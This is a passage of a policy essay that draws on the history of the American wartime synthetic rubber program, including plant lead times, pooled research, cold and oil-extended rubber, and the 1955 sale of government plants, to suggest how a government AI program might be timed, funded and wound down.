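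Guayule, a shrub that produces rubber, would have been good insurance against a shortage. But rubber prices collapsed in the Depression, and few politicians would have paid farmers to grow an expensive substitute for something so cheap. In March 1942 Congress passed a law providing $45 million for guayule, but most of the shrubs were plowed under before they could yield much.

Starting on synthetic rubber earlier would have required the least foresight, because the companies and the government's own advisers had already proposed it. In August 1940 those advisers recommended building plants to make 100,000 tons a year. If the plants had taken 24 to 30 months, they would have been running by February 1943. Another 100,000 tons that year would have closed more than a third of the gap in GR-S, and engineers would have learned sooner which processes caused trouble. Instead, as late as September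 1941, Rubber Reserve told Standard Oil to stop engineering work on a butadiene plant at Baton Rouge, though Standard continued at its own expense.

Field also claims that the rubber shortage helped make an invasion of France in 1943 nearly impossible. He takes the rise in American rubber consumption from 1943 to 1944, about 222,000 tons, as a rough measure of the rubber the invasion required. The entire stockpile at the end of 1943 would have fallen about 83,000 tons short of that amount.

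This estimate is probably too high, because some of the extra rubber in 1944 went to civilians once synthetic rubber became plentiful. Rubber was also only one obstacle to a 1943 invasion. Field lists the shortage of landing craft separately, although Conversable Economist, summarizing him, writes that the lack of rubber caused it. Still, the army had little rubber to spare even in 1944, when it took tires from vehicles at home and shipped them to Europe. The rubber shortage alone would have made invading in 1943 a serious gamble.

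Field's verdict explains the most of the three. The country needed synthetic rubber by 1942, as American Affairs says, and the rubber came too late for the original plan, as Solo says. Both facts are largely the result of what the government failed to do in 1940 and 1941, when it could still buy rubber and had time to build plants.

### Two years for a plant, months for a model

In May 1941 Frank Howard of Standard Oil told officials that large-scale production would take 24 to 30 months. The RFC had suggested 18. Output caught up with wartime demand a little over two years after the big expansion of January 1942, within Howard's estimate. The alcohol program was faster. The government approved most of it in May 1942, and the first of the large plants was finished by April 1943.

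A two-year wait for rubber was bearable because an army truck needed much the same tires in 1944 as in 1942. But AI capabilities can change greatly within months. If a secure data center takes 24 months to build and companies release a major new model every six months, a government that orders the center today will open it when the fourth new generation arrives. The safety tests it planned at the start may be useless by then.

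The government should therefore order buildings and electricity early but choose the safety methods late. The Rubber Survey Committee could not separate these decisions, because a plant designed for butylene could not simply switch to alcohol. A data center can run whichever tests are best when it opens. Officials would need to settle its size, power supply and physical security in advance, but could leave most of the software until much later.

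The experience with alcohol also supports paying for a crude method that already works while a better one is being developed. For AI, the crude method might be to have people review everything a powerful model does in sensitive work. That would be slow and very expensive, and an automated monitor might eventually do it for much less. But if the monitor arrives a year late, as the petroleum plants did, the reviewers will have been worth the money.

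A program can also meet the target it measures and still run short of something else it needs. In 1944 the country had synthetic rubber piling up in warehouses but not enough natural rubber or mixing machinery to go with it. Similarly, an AI program might double the computing power available for safety tests but have too few people able to design the tests and interpret the results. Those people take years to train, so officials would have to start recruiting them at least as early as they started adding computing power.

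Extra time would also be harder to get. The rubber program gained a year because the Allies could choose when to invade, but an AI program would have to persuade companies, and possibly foreign rivals, to wait. It would be safer to secure some of what the program needs beforehand, for instance by paying AI companies now for the right to use part of their computing power for safety tests in an emergency. As with rubber in 1940, this might look like a waste of money if the emergency never came, but it would be far cheaper than building the same capacity after one had begun.

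## Whether pooled companies kept inventing

While the plants made GR-S by the common recipe of 1942, the government paid companies and universities to look for improvements. This research steadily improved the rubber, but the largest advances came mostly from companies that hoped to profit from them outside the program. Whether sharing held back the program's research matters for AI, because an AI company that stopped changing its methods for even a year would fall far behind.

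### What the government paid for

By the middle of 1952 the RFC had spent $40.9 million on synthetic rubber research, according to Solo. Companies received $24.4 million, universities $12.9 million, and research institutes and others $3.6 million. The Big Four took a little over half of the companies' share. More than half of the university money, $7.6 million, went to the University of Akron to run a government laboratory that made and tested experimental rubber, which left about $5.3 million for other university research.

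The program had two aims. The first was to develop a synthetic rubber for heavy truck and aircraft tires, which still needed natural rubber. A tire bends as it rolls, and GR-S turned so much of that movement into heat that it could ruin a thick tire. The second aim was to make synthetic rubber good and cheap enough to compete with natural rubber after the war. Committees of company and university scientists chose and assigned the projects.

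Paul Greer, a chemical engineer, joined the Rubber Director's office in 1943 and ran the government's rubber research from 1950 to 1955. Peter Morris, a historian of the program, interviewed him (Greer and Morris 1985). Much of the wartime work Greer describes consisted of small adjustments. One engineer redesigned the stirring blades in the reactors because the plants were using too much of an expensive additive. At a plant in California, Greer's team found that a slightly cooler reactor made slightly better rubber, but the improvement did not justify the lost output in 1944, when the army needed tires.

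### Cold rubber

Much colder reactors made much better rubber because at low temperatures the chains grow more regularly and form less gel, a tangled material that is hard to process and weakens the tire. Wartime GR-S treads wore out a little sooner than natural rubber treads, but Solo cites estimates that treads made from cold rubber, with improved carbon black, lasted 10 to 30 percent longer.

Goodrich had known about cold rubber before the war. Its research chiefs told Solo that the company had put nine patents covering a complete cold rubber process into the pool and suggested using it, but that officials refused because refrigeration machinery was scarce. The wartime head of rubber research gave Solo a second reason, that the tire companies did not want to adjust to yet another material. Both objections lost most of their force when the war ended. When Solo asked the Goodrich researchers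 why they had not pushed the idea then, they replied that they were not interested. Their research contract did not let them keep any improvement to GR-S, so they carried out the projects they were assigned.

In 1945, American investigators brought back reports of German work on cold rubber. The work interested Phillips Petroleum, which made butadiene for the government but no GR-S, and wanted to enter the rubber business after the war with some advantage over companies that had years of experience. Phillips turned the German theory into a working process, which in Solo's account the RFC adopted only in 1949. By the end of that year, half of the operating capacity made cold rubber.

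Greer gives the government more credit. He says its researchers also used the German findings and spent years looking for a catalyst that would work quickly in the cold without spoiling the rubber. He recalls that Phillips was making experimental rubber under a government research agreement in 1947, while Solo says Phillips had no such contract until about 1950. Solo's accounts show $1.3 million going to Phillips by 1952 but do not give the dates. If Greer is right, cold rubber came partly from the program and partly from Phillips's ambition to get ahead of it.

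### Oil-extended rubber and a 24-year dispute

Oil-extended rubber began with Pfau, a young Goodrich chemist. Long polymer chains make rubber strong but too tough for a tire factory to work with, so GR-S plants added a chemical that kept the chains short. Pfau proposed leaving them long and softening the rubber with oil. Oil was far cheaper than butadiene or styrene, and Solo thinks the method cut raw material costs by perhaps 20 percent.

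Goodrich's managers did not want the trouble of developing Pfau's idea for a new rubber, and he took it to General Tire, which hired him. General ran a government plant but could not try the process there without disclosing it, so the company turned to Polymer Corporation in Canada. The two companies brought out the new rubber in 1951.

In October 1950, according to Greer, General Tire told his office that it could make 22 percent more rubber without using any more scarce materials, but would explain how only after the government agreed to pay. Officials wouldn't pay for something they might already know, and the company wouldn't risk revealing its method without payment. Economists call this problem Arrow's information paradox. A buyer can't judge a secret without learning it, and after learning it has little reason to pay. Early in 1951, Goodyear described a process that looked much the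 same, and the government put it into production.

Officials had come close to the idea three years earlier. In October 1947 an Iowa tire maker received a batch of unusually tough cold rubber for a government test. The factory mixed in about 20 percent oil, instead of the usual 5 percent, to make the rubber workable. The tires did rather well, but nobody followed up because manufacturers then wanted natural rubber.

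General applied for a patent in November 1950. The Patent Office refused it, but in December 1960 a judge ordered the office to grant it. Firestone would not pay royalties. Greer recalls that a Cleveland court upheld the patent in 1972, and that an appeals court also upheld it in 1973 but ruled that the invention fell within General's research agreement with the government, so the government could license anyone it liked. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in October 1974. General won a separate case in Britain, where the research agreement did not apply.

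The ruling weakens one of Solo's examples, since he had counted General among the companies with no research contract. Greer describes General's agreement as limited. But the ruling also supports Solo's larger point about rewards. General had hired the inventor, paid for the development and won its patent case, but the American courts still left it little to collect.

### Rubber like the tree's

General also developed black masterbatch, which is rubber with carbon black added while it is still a milky liquid. Tire factories normally used heavy machines to grind carbon black into solid rubber. General's method was cleaner and needed less machinery, so it would have been valuable in 1944, when factories were short of mixing machines.

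The most valuable goal was a synthetic copy of natural rubber, made from isoprene, which would end the need for imported rubber in heavy tires. Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone all succeeded at about the time the government sold its plants. Solo reports that they announced their success six months after the sale and finds the timing suspicious. Greer remembers that Goodrich announced it in December 1954 and Firestone early the next spring, both before the sale. Greer's dates make it less likely that the companies waited until they owned the plants, although they already knew that the government meant to sell.

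Goodrich told Greer's office that it had been testing a new catalyst from the German chemist Karl Ziegler, hoping to make a better plastic. Infrared analysis of one product showed a pattern characteristic of natural rubber. Goodrich said it had paid for the work itself, outside its research contract. The Justice Department sued because the contract gave the government free use of anything Goodrich learned about general-purpose synthetic rubber, whoever had paid for it. Firestone had used a different catalyst, based on lithium, and published its process without arguing about ownership.

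Solo concludes that the program failed at its main task, because the companies had either used public money for secret projects or solved the country's most important rubber problem through work the committees had not requested. This judgment is somewhat unfair to the committees, since Ziegler's catalyst was new and they could not have assigned work on it much sooner. But three companies had been working on the problem privately while the government was paying them to work on related ones.

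### Paid to try

Solo writes that the program "never transcended mere routine", and he blames the way the government paid for research. A company with a research contract got its costs back whether or not it found anything, and every other operator could use what it found. The committees that handed out the money came from the organizations that received it, and no independent official had the technical knowledge to stop a weak project or move its money to a better one. The program sponsored no research on butyl or on getting more butadiene from petroleum, apparently out of deference to the companies that held the patents.

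He adds that General and Phillips made no further significant discoveries once they had full research contracts. This is weaker evidence, because they had only about five years before the government sold the plants, and few companies make two such advances that quickly.

Morris (2017) reaches a similar verdict in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, a much fuller study of the research. He judges that the cooperative effort ultimately failed and thinks vigorous competition best encourages innovation. In his view, government programs of this kind are far better at improving existing products than at creating new ones.

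When Morris put Solo's argument to him, Greer rejected it. He said the only basically new development after the program was the Ziegler type of catalyst, and that the companies would have been slower to use it without the knowledge and staff they had built up in the program. He agreed that the wartime research had laid the foundation of modern polymer science. Peter Debye, who already had a Nobel Prize, and Paul Flory, who later won one, took part. The program also produced useful special rubbers. When the army found during the Korean War that some of its rubber parts became brittle in winter, the Akron laboratory already had a rubber that stayed flexible. Greer thought that without cold rubber and oil extension, the government would have sold its plants for little more than scrap value.

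Greer was defending his own work, and Solo credits some of the advances he lists to outsiders. But Greer's point about science is a good one, because a company has little reason to pay for basic research on how polymer chains form when its rivals will benefit as much as it does. Solo agrees that governments should consider funding such research. He also grants that the patent pool got plants running quickly in wartime, as it was meant to. The arrangement served the country well in 1942, when it needed large quantities of a known product, but poorly after the war, when synthetic rubber had to compete with natural rubber on quality and price.

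### Sharing or the fixed fee

The GR-S plants combined sharing, state ownership and guaranteed fees, so it is hard to know which of them discouraged invention. A simple example separates the effects of sharing and guaranteed fees. Suppose an improvement costs $300,000 to develop and saves $100,000 a year in each plant that uses it. A company that owns one plant gets its money back in three years, even if it has to give the improvement to its rivals for free. It gains less than it would by keeping the improvement secret, because its rivals' costs fall too and competition may push prices down. A company that runs a plant for a fixed fee gains nothing from the improvement, whether it shares it or keeps it secret.

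The history offers a few rough comparisons.

| Company and product | Who owned the plants | Did it have to share its findings? | Could it profit from improvements? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodrich, GR-S | US government | Yes | Hardly | It knew about cold rubber but did not pursue it |
| Standard Oil, butyl | US government | Kept its patents, but licensed the government | Hardly | Little progress until after the plants were sold |
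| Polymer, butyl | Canadian government | Yes, with Standard | Yes | It stopped inner tubes from cracking in the cold |

The most useful case is Polymer, which the Canadian government owned but ran for profit. Polymer had agreed to exchange patents and technical information with Standard. Its sales suffered because butyl inner tubes became brittle in Canadian winters. It asked Standard for help and, when Standard had no ready answer, solved the problem itself by adding oil, which also made the rubber cheaper. Standard later claimed to have solved it too. Neither state ownership nor sharing stopped Polymer from inventing. Standard still held its own patents, but it had nothing to gain from a better process and let butyl stagnate.

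The guaranteed fee probably did more harm to invention than the pool did. One Canadian company is not enough evidence to prove this, and Goodrich's researchers said that having to give up their findings discouraged them. But Streb's comparison of German fixed prices with American cost-plus contracts also supports this conclusion.

### Why an AI recipe would not keep

A frozen recipe would go out of date much sooner in AI than it did in rubber. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured AI models by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. The length of task that the best models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, two years would bring

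2^(24 / 3.6) ≈ 100

times longer tasks. The trend may not last, and it comes largely from software work. But a government that froze the companies' methods for as long as it took to build the rubber plants could find itself directing models that were almost useless by comparison with those outside the program.

Much of this progress comes from better methods, which are what a pool would share. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that algorithms account for much of the recent gain in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A government therefore could not judge a company's contribution by the size of its data centers.

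Training methods include the choice of data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁹ calculations, far fewer than frontier models use, so the split may be different for frontier models. All the recipes and datasets they tested were public, which is some evidence that AI researchers can share a great deal and still keep inventing, though many of them had other rewards, such as reputation and customers.

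The leading companies clearly think their unpublished methods are worth protecting. METR, the nonprofit where Kinniment and her colleagues work, spent months studying confidential data on Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, a pool might make the leading company less willing to fund the next discovery.

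### Whether the government wants more invention

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main finding is that the pace of progress has doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI that does AI research probably accounts for most of the increase. The rubber program has different lessons for officials who want to encourage this and those who want to restrain it.

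A government that wants faster progress should avoid paying AI companies a fixed fee for everything they do. Customers already pay these companies for better models, and a program that bought only part of the companies' output would preserve that incentive. The program could pool the results of failed experiments so that others don't repeat them, and still let each company profit from what it builds.

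The rubber program's weak incentives may appeal to a government that wants slower AI progress, but they did not stop invention entirely. General took its process to Canada, and an AI company might move its best research to a subsidiary or a country outside the program. Sharing methods would also help trailing companies catch up, even as the leaders slowed down. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that many past algorithmic improvements gave larger gains when developers used more computing power. It presents this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithms would not work without limits on computing power.

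Computing power for research may be a better thing to restrict. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's help explains less than half of the company's speedup, and not the 80 percent that METR estimated, once one allows for the extra computing power that its researchers probably received. One of the models he uses is

progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

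If AI doubles research labor and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If both double, progress becomes twice as fast. In this example, a cap on research computing would therefore remove more than half of the gain, and officials would not need to know which ideas researchers were testing.

Such a cap would need a definition of research that makes models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies cannot escape a limit by renaming a project, while leaving computing power available for safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and not pass each limit until they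 can understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable while staying under the limit.

A government that mainly wants safer AI has a harder task than either of these, because it needs companies to invent safety methods quickly even if their other work slows. Fixed fees would be a bad way to get these methods. Pfau's managers at Goodrich had no reason to develop a good idea that would bring them only trouble, and an AI company might treat a safety technique the same way. The government could instead reward sharing by paying the inventor a bonus each time another company adopted its technique, after independent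 tests had shown that it worked on that company's models.

The testers could also avoid the problem that General and Greer's office faced in 1950. METR examined Anthropic's confidential data and published its conclusions without giving the data to rivals. A similar body could examine a secret safety method, tell the government whether it was new and useful, and keep the details private until the two sides had agreed on a price. It would need skilled people to design the tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models tried to design new evaluations in METR's November update, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

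## How the plants went back to private owners

In 1946 a federal committee recommended selling the rubber plants and ending the government's role in the business, but the main sale did not come until 1955. By then a few oil, chemical and tire companies had run the plants at public expense for more than a decade, and almost no one else could compete to buy them.

### Nine years of waiting

The Interagency Policy Committee on Rubber, known as the Batt Committee, divided the plants into an efficient "basic" group and a "fringe" group. The government would sell the fringe plants at whatever price it could get. It would sell the basic plants only if the buyers agreed to keep making synthetic rubber and took enough capacity to form the core of a strong industry. The committee refused to sell the basic plants one at a time because the government would then have been competing with its own first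 buyers.

The government soon disposed of the fringe plants, some for scrap and some to make products such as rubber-based paint. Du Pont bought the neoprene plant. Chemical companies bought four of the five styrene plants, since styrene had many uses besides rubber. But according to Solo, Phillips Petroleum was the only company that seemed eager to buy butadiene and GR-S plants.

The others had good reason to be cautious. In 1949 the country made about 394,000 long tons of synthetic rubber, 341,000 of them in government plants, although it had capacity for nearly a million. GR-S still had customers because world demand had outgrown the supply of natural rubber, but it would probably have lost them if natural rubber had become much cheaper. A company that bought a plant would have risked its own money on the price of natural rubber, while one that already ran a plant could keep collecting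 its fee without that risk.

Congress feared losing the industry. The Rubber Act of 1948 required the country to keep enough plants for an emergency and to make and use a minimum amount of synthetic rubber every year. It called for government ownership to end as soon as national security allowed, but it forbade the sale of the remaining plants until Congress passed another law. In January 1950 President Truman told Congress that a stockpile of natural rubber large enough for any emergency was impractical. He wanted GR-S to make up at least a quarter of the combined use of GR-S and natural rubber, with a minimum of 200,000 tons a year.

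To guarantee that minimum, the government could order manufacturers to use GR-S in certain products. These orders made the plants harder to sell, because after a sale a small tire maker might have had to buy its rubber from its larger competitors. Truman accepted that officials would have to ensure fair terms for such customers, and hoped that growing demand would soon make the orders unnecessary.

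Truman's message came with a plan by his assistant John Steelman, who expected the operators to have a large advantage in any sale. They had the trained staff, controlled much of the market, and had been doing private research since at least 1948. An outsider would also need more than $2.5 million a year in working capital to run a single GR-S plant. Steelman therefore proposed that the government carry some of the early risk for smaller buyers and limit how much capacity one company could own. A company would have needed special permission from the President to own three successive stages of production. The government would also have tried to agree with patent owners on a maximum royalty before the sale and publish it for every bidder.

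Congress did not adopt the plan. On June 24, 1950, Truman signed a two-year extension of the existing act, and North Korea invaded the South within a day. The government needed the plants again, and Steelman's protections for outsiders never took effect.

### The Disposal Act of 1953

Dwight Eisenhower had promised in his campaign to take the government out of competition with private business. Time's *The Government Is Getting Out of Business* counted about 100 kinds of business that the government ran, with $40 billion invested in them. In 1953 Eisenhower approved an RFC plan to sell 28 rubber plants at negotiated prices. Time reported an asking price of $350 million, about $200 million less than the plants had cost to build.

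In August Eisenhower signed the Rubber Producing Facilities Disposal Act, which created a three-man commission to find buyers. The law, reprinted in the US Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014), had four main aims: to get the government full fair value, to ensure the country still had the rubber it needed in a war, to make synthetic rubber a free, competitive industry, and to let small businesses buy a fair share of the output at fair prices.

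Several of the rules favored newcomers. A buyer had to be technically competent but did not need experience running a rubber plant. It could pay as little as a quarter of the price in cash and the rest over up to ten years. The commission had to accept proposals for at least six months and then negotiate for at least seven. Its members and negotiators could not work for a buyer until two years after leaving, and could go to prison if they did so sooner.

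The Attorney General had up to 90 days to say whether the sales would violate antitrust law. The sales would then go ahead unless either house of Congress voted against them within 60 days. If one house blocked a single sale, every other buyer would have 30 days to back out. If the remaining plants could not make at least 500,000 tons of GR-S and 43,000 tons of butyl a year, none of the sales would go through. This made it risky for Congress to object to any one buyer.

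In January 1955 the commission recommended selling plants that could make 689,600 tons of GR-S and 90,000 tons of butyl. Some members of Congress introduced resolutions in both houses to block the sale of the California plants to Shell. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Adverse report on resolutions disapproving proposed sale to Shell Chemical Corp* recommended rejecting them, although a minority of the committee dissented. The House Committee on Armed Services' *Disapproving proposed sale to Shell Oil Co* also opposed blocking the sale, and it went through.

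### One bidder for most of the plants

The commission had received 56 proposals from 35 prospective buyers, which sounds like a lively auction. Solo's breakdown shows where the competition was.

| Type of plant | Bids | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GR-S | One for each plant, except two in Los Angeles | The companies already running them, except Shell in Los Angeles |
| Butadiene | 15 bidders for eight plants | Companies connected with the previous operators, with one exception |
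| Butyl | Only from Standard Oil or its affiliates | Standard Oil and its affiliates |

The exception in butadiene was the Houston plant, which Food Machinery and Chemical Corporation won over Sinclair, the company that had been running it. Time reported that two partnerships between tire and oil companies, Goodrich-Gulf Chemicals and Texas-U.S. Chemical, jointly bought a butadiene plant in Port Neches, Texas, with a capacity of 197,000 tons a year. Steelman had wanted to restrict such combinations.

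Solo finds it suspicious that the GR-S operators never bid for one another's plants, and he does not rule out a conspiracy. When the commission rejected General Tire's bid for a plant as too low, no other operator made an offer. He thinks the usual excuse, that only an operator knew how to run a plant, is weak. Outsiders bid for butadiene plants even though these depended on the refineries next door, while GR-S plants were often half a continent away from the tire factories they supplied.

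Outsiders may have stayed away for a more ordinary commercial reason. A chemical company could hope to find other uses for butadiene, but it would have had to sell most of its GR-S to tire companies that were buying GR-S plants of their own. The operators' failure to bid against one another is harder to explain. They may have expected the Attorney General to object if one of them took over a rival's plant, or they may have had an understanding, though Solo has no direct evidence of one.

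With so few bids, nobody can be sure that the government got a fair price. The commission put its prices at about 99 percent of the plants' replacement cost, less an allowance for wear and obsolescence. It also said it had always sold to the highest bidder, but some plants had only one. *Time* gave the original cost of 27 plants as $500 million and their book value as $160 million, so a fair price depended heavily on the method of calculation.

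### Patents built into the walls

Patents made it even harder for an outsider to bid. The government had let operators build their own processes into public plants, at the start and in later expansions or refits. During the program the government could use these inventions on agreed terms, but a private owner would need new terms. The machinery might also be of little use for any other process.

Before the sale, the commission asked the companies which rights they claimed. Standard Oil listed 272 patents, of which 163 covered butyl and 56 covered butadiene. Phillips claimed patents and trade secrets in the butadiene plant it had designed, and said it would charge those who used them for "private (as distinguished from Government) benefit". Phillips made similar claims on equipment at Port Neches and Houston, which other companies had been running.

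The commission passed these claims on to bidders without saying which of them were valid. It also gave them a thick brochure of patent agreements, with a warning that its commentary did not interpret any of them. Take a newcomer that wanted the Port Neches plant. If the patent owners had asked for three-eighths of a cent a pound, the rate that the wartime butadiene agreement set for newcomers' private business, a full year's output would have cost

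197,000 × 2,000 × $0.00375 ≈ $1.5 million.

An operator with its own patents might owe much less, and could bid more for the plant.

The end dates of the sharing agreements added to the uncertainty. The GR-S agreement ended in 1946, the styrene agreement in 1948, and those for butadiene and butyl in 1952. By the time of the sale, the operators had had about nine years to improve GR-S outside the original pool, but only about three for butadiene. Cold rubber and oil-extended rubber, the most valuable improvements in GR-S, came during those nine years. The Rubber Act of 1948 also had a section on patent pooling (US Code, 2011), but it evidently did not settle what a buyer would owe. After the sale, the owners negotiated over their conflicting claims under threat of lawsuits.

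Solo thinks the government should have resolved these claims while it still owned the plants, by standardizing the processes or by allowing only changes whose ownership was settled. A ban on disputed processes might have delayed cold rubber. Officials could instead have allowed a new process if its owner named the royalty future buyers would pay, which would have delayed some improvements, but much less than a ban.

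### A real exit, with familiar owners

The government sold most of a major industry within a few months after controlling nearly all of it, which is rare enough to deserve credit. Manufacturers that had to buy GR-S from the government in 1954 could choose among several private companies after the sale. Congress passed special laws for unsold plants at Baytown, Texas, and Institute, West Virginia, in 1955 and for one at Louisville, Kentucky, in 1956. In 1961 it abolished the federal corporation that had taken over the remaining contracts.

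Solo complains that the sale left the wartime participants in permanent control. Standard Oil and its licensees were the only butyl producers, and a few large companies dominated the rest of the industry, as they already dominated tires and petrochemicals. He concedes that these companies and their industries were vigorous. The evidence on who owned the plants mostly supports him. Shell and Food Machinery were exceptions, but neither was a small business. The government did leave the industry, but its choice of operators in 1941 and 1942 had largely determined who would own it afterward.

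Canada avoided this problem with Polymer, a company the government set up after the war when no private buyer appeared for its plant in Ontario. The government gave Polymer an independent board. The company gradually ended its contracts with private operators, and by 1951 it ran all its own facilities. It paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. Solo thinks the United States could have done the same with part of its industry and later sold the shares on the stock exchange, where investors would not have needed to know how to make rubber. He accepts that a single company that owned every American plant would have had too much power.

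### What an AI program could give back

An AI program would have fewer buildings to give back than the rubber program did. The government could sell any data centers it had built, but only before the chips went out of date. If it waited as long as it did with the rubber plants, a buyer would be paying mainly for the land, the building and the grid connection.

Shared methods are much harder to return than plants. Suppose three companies spend two years exchanging ways to train and control their models, and a fourth stays out or is never invited. When the program ends, the government can lease the fourth company the same computers, but the other three will still know what they learned and will have built newer methods on top of it. Phillips was able to enter the GR-S business late because it had a better process. An AI company with a new idea might do the same, but it would have much less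 time to catch up than Phillips had.

It would be better for the government to license what the companies had shared than to publish it, because publication would also help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse the methods. The license would be open to every domestic developer that met set security standards, at a price agreed before the program began. The companies would resist this more than the rubber companies resisted pooling patents, but they would resist less if the license covered only safety methods.

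### Expiry dates, open entry and audits

An expiry date alone did little to get the government out of the rubber business. The Rubber Act was due to lapse in June 1950, but Congress extended it that year and changed the date again in 1952 and 1953. It ended on May 1, 1955, except at the Baytown and Institute plants, where Congress kept it in force a little longer. The deadlines made Congress review the program, but the act did not provide for what would happen to the plants if it lapsed. The proposed AGI consortium's five-year limit could have the same problem.

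The 1953 law used deadlines better, because the sales went ahead after the commission reported unless Congress objected. An AI law could likewise direct officials to sell the computers and close the program on a fixed date unless Congress voted to keep it. Any duty to share safety methods should last until the sale is complete. The rubber program's GR-S agreement ended nine years before the sale, which gave the operators time to build up an advantage in plants they did not own.

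The program also opened to outsiders too late. By 1955 buyers needed no experience, but this made little difference because outsiders still lacked staff, patents and customers. An AI program would do better to admit new companies while it was running. The government could reserve some computing time for them, place their engineers in shared safety projects, and require members to document their work well enough for others to use it.

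Independent review had a mixed record. The Attorney General examined the sales before they closed and, to Solo's surprise, accepted the bidding without protest. For the later Baytown sale, Congress cut his review time from as much as 90 days to seven. The Justice Department kept reporting on the industry after the sales. Its *3d report of Attorney General on competition in synthetic rubber industry* (1958) was followed by at least five more, including the *8th report of Attorney General on competition in synthetic rubber industry* (1964), which covered 1962. Antitrust law still applied to the buyers, so the department could sue if it found abuses, but by then breaking up the industry would have meant undoing the government's own sale. Auditors of an AI program should start earlier, report each year on whether outsiders can still get in, and be able to withhold funding from a member that is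 keeping them out.

An AI program could easily adopt one safeguard, the two-year ban on working for a buyer, almost unchanged. The national security clause in the rubber contracts would need more work. For ten years, it required owners to bring equivalent capacity back into production within 180 days if the government asked. They could have more time if they were short of workers or materials, and Solo points out that they would be in a war. An AI company that had promised computing power for an emergency might similarly find that every chip was already serving customers. Officials could test the promise once a year by asking for the computers for a day.

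Governments should also keep their own experts. In 1956 the government ended its rubber research program, which was costing about $1 million a year, and put its Akron laboratories up for sale. Firestone bought them. Solo objected to losing that expertise. The loss mattered less for rubber, by then a fairly settled product, than it would for AI models that kept changing after a program ended.
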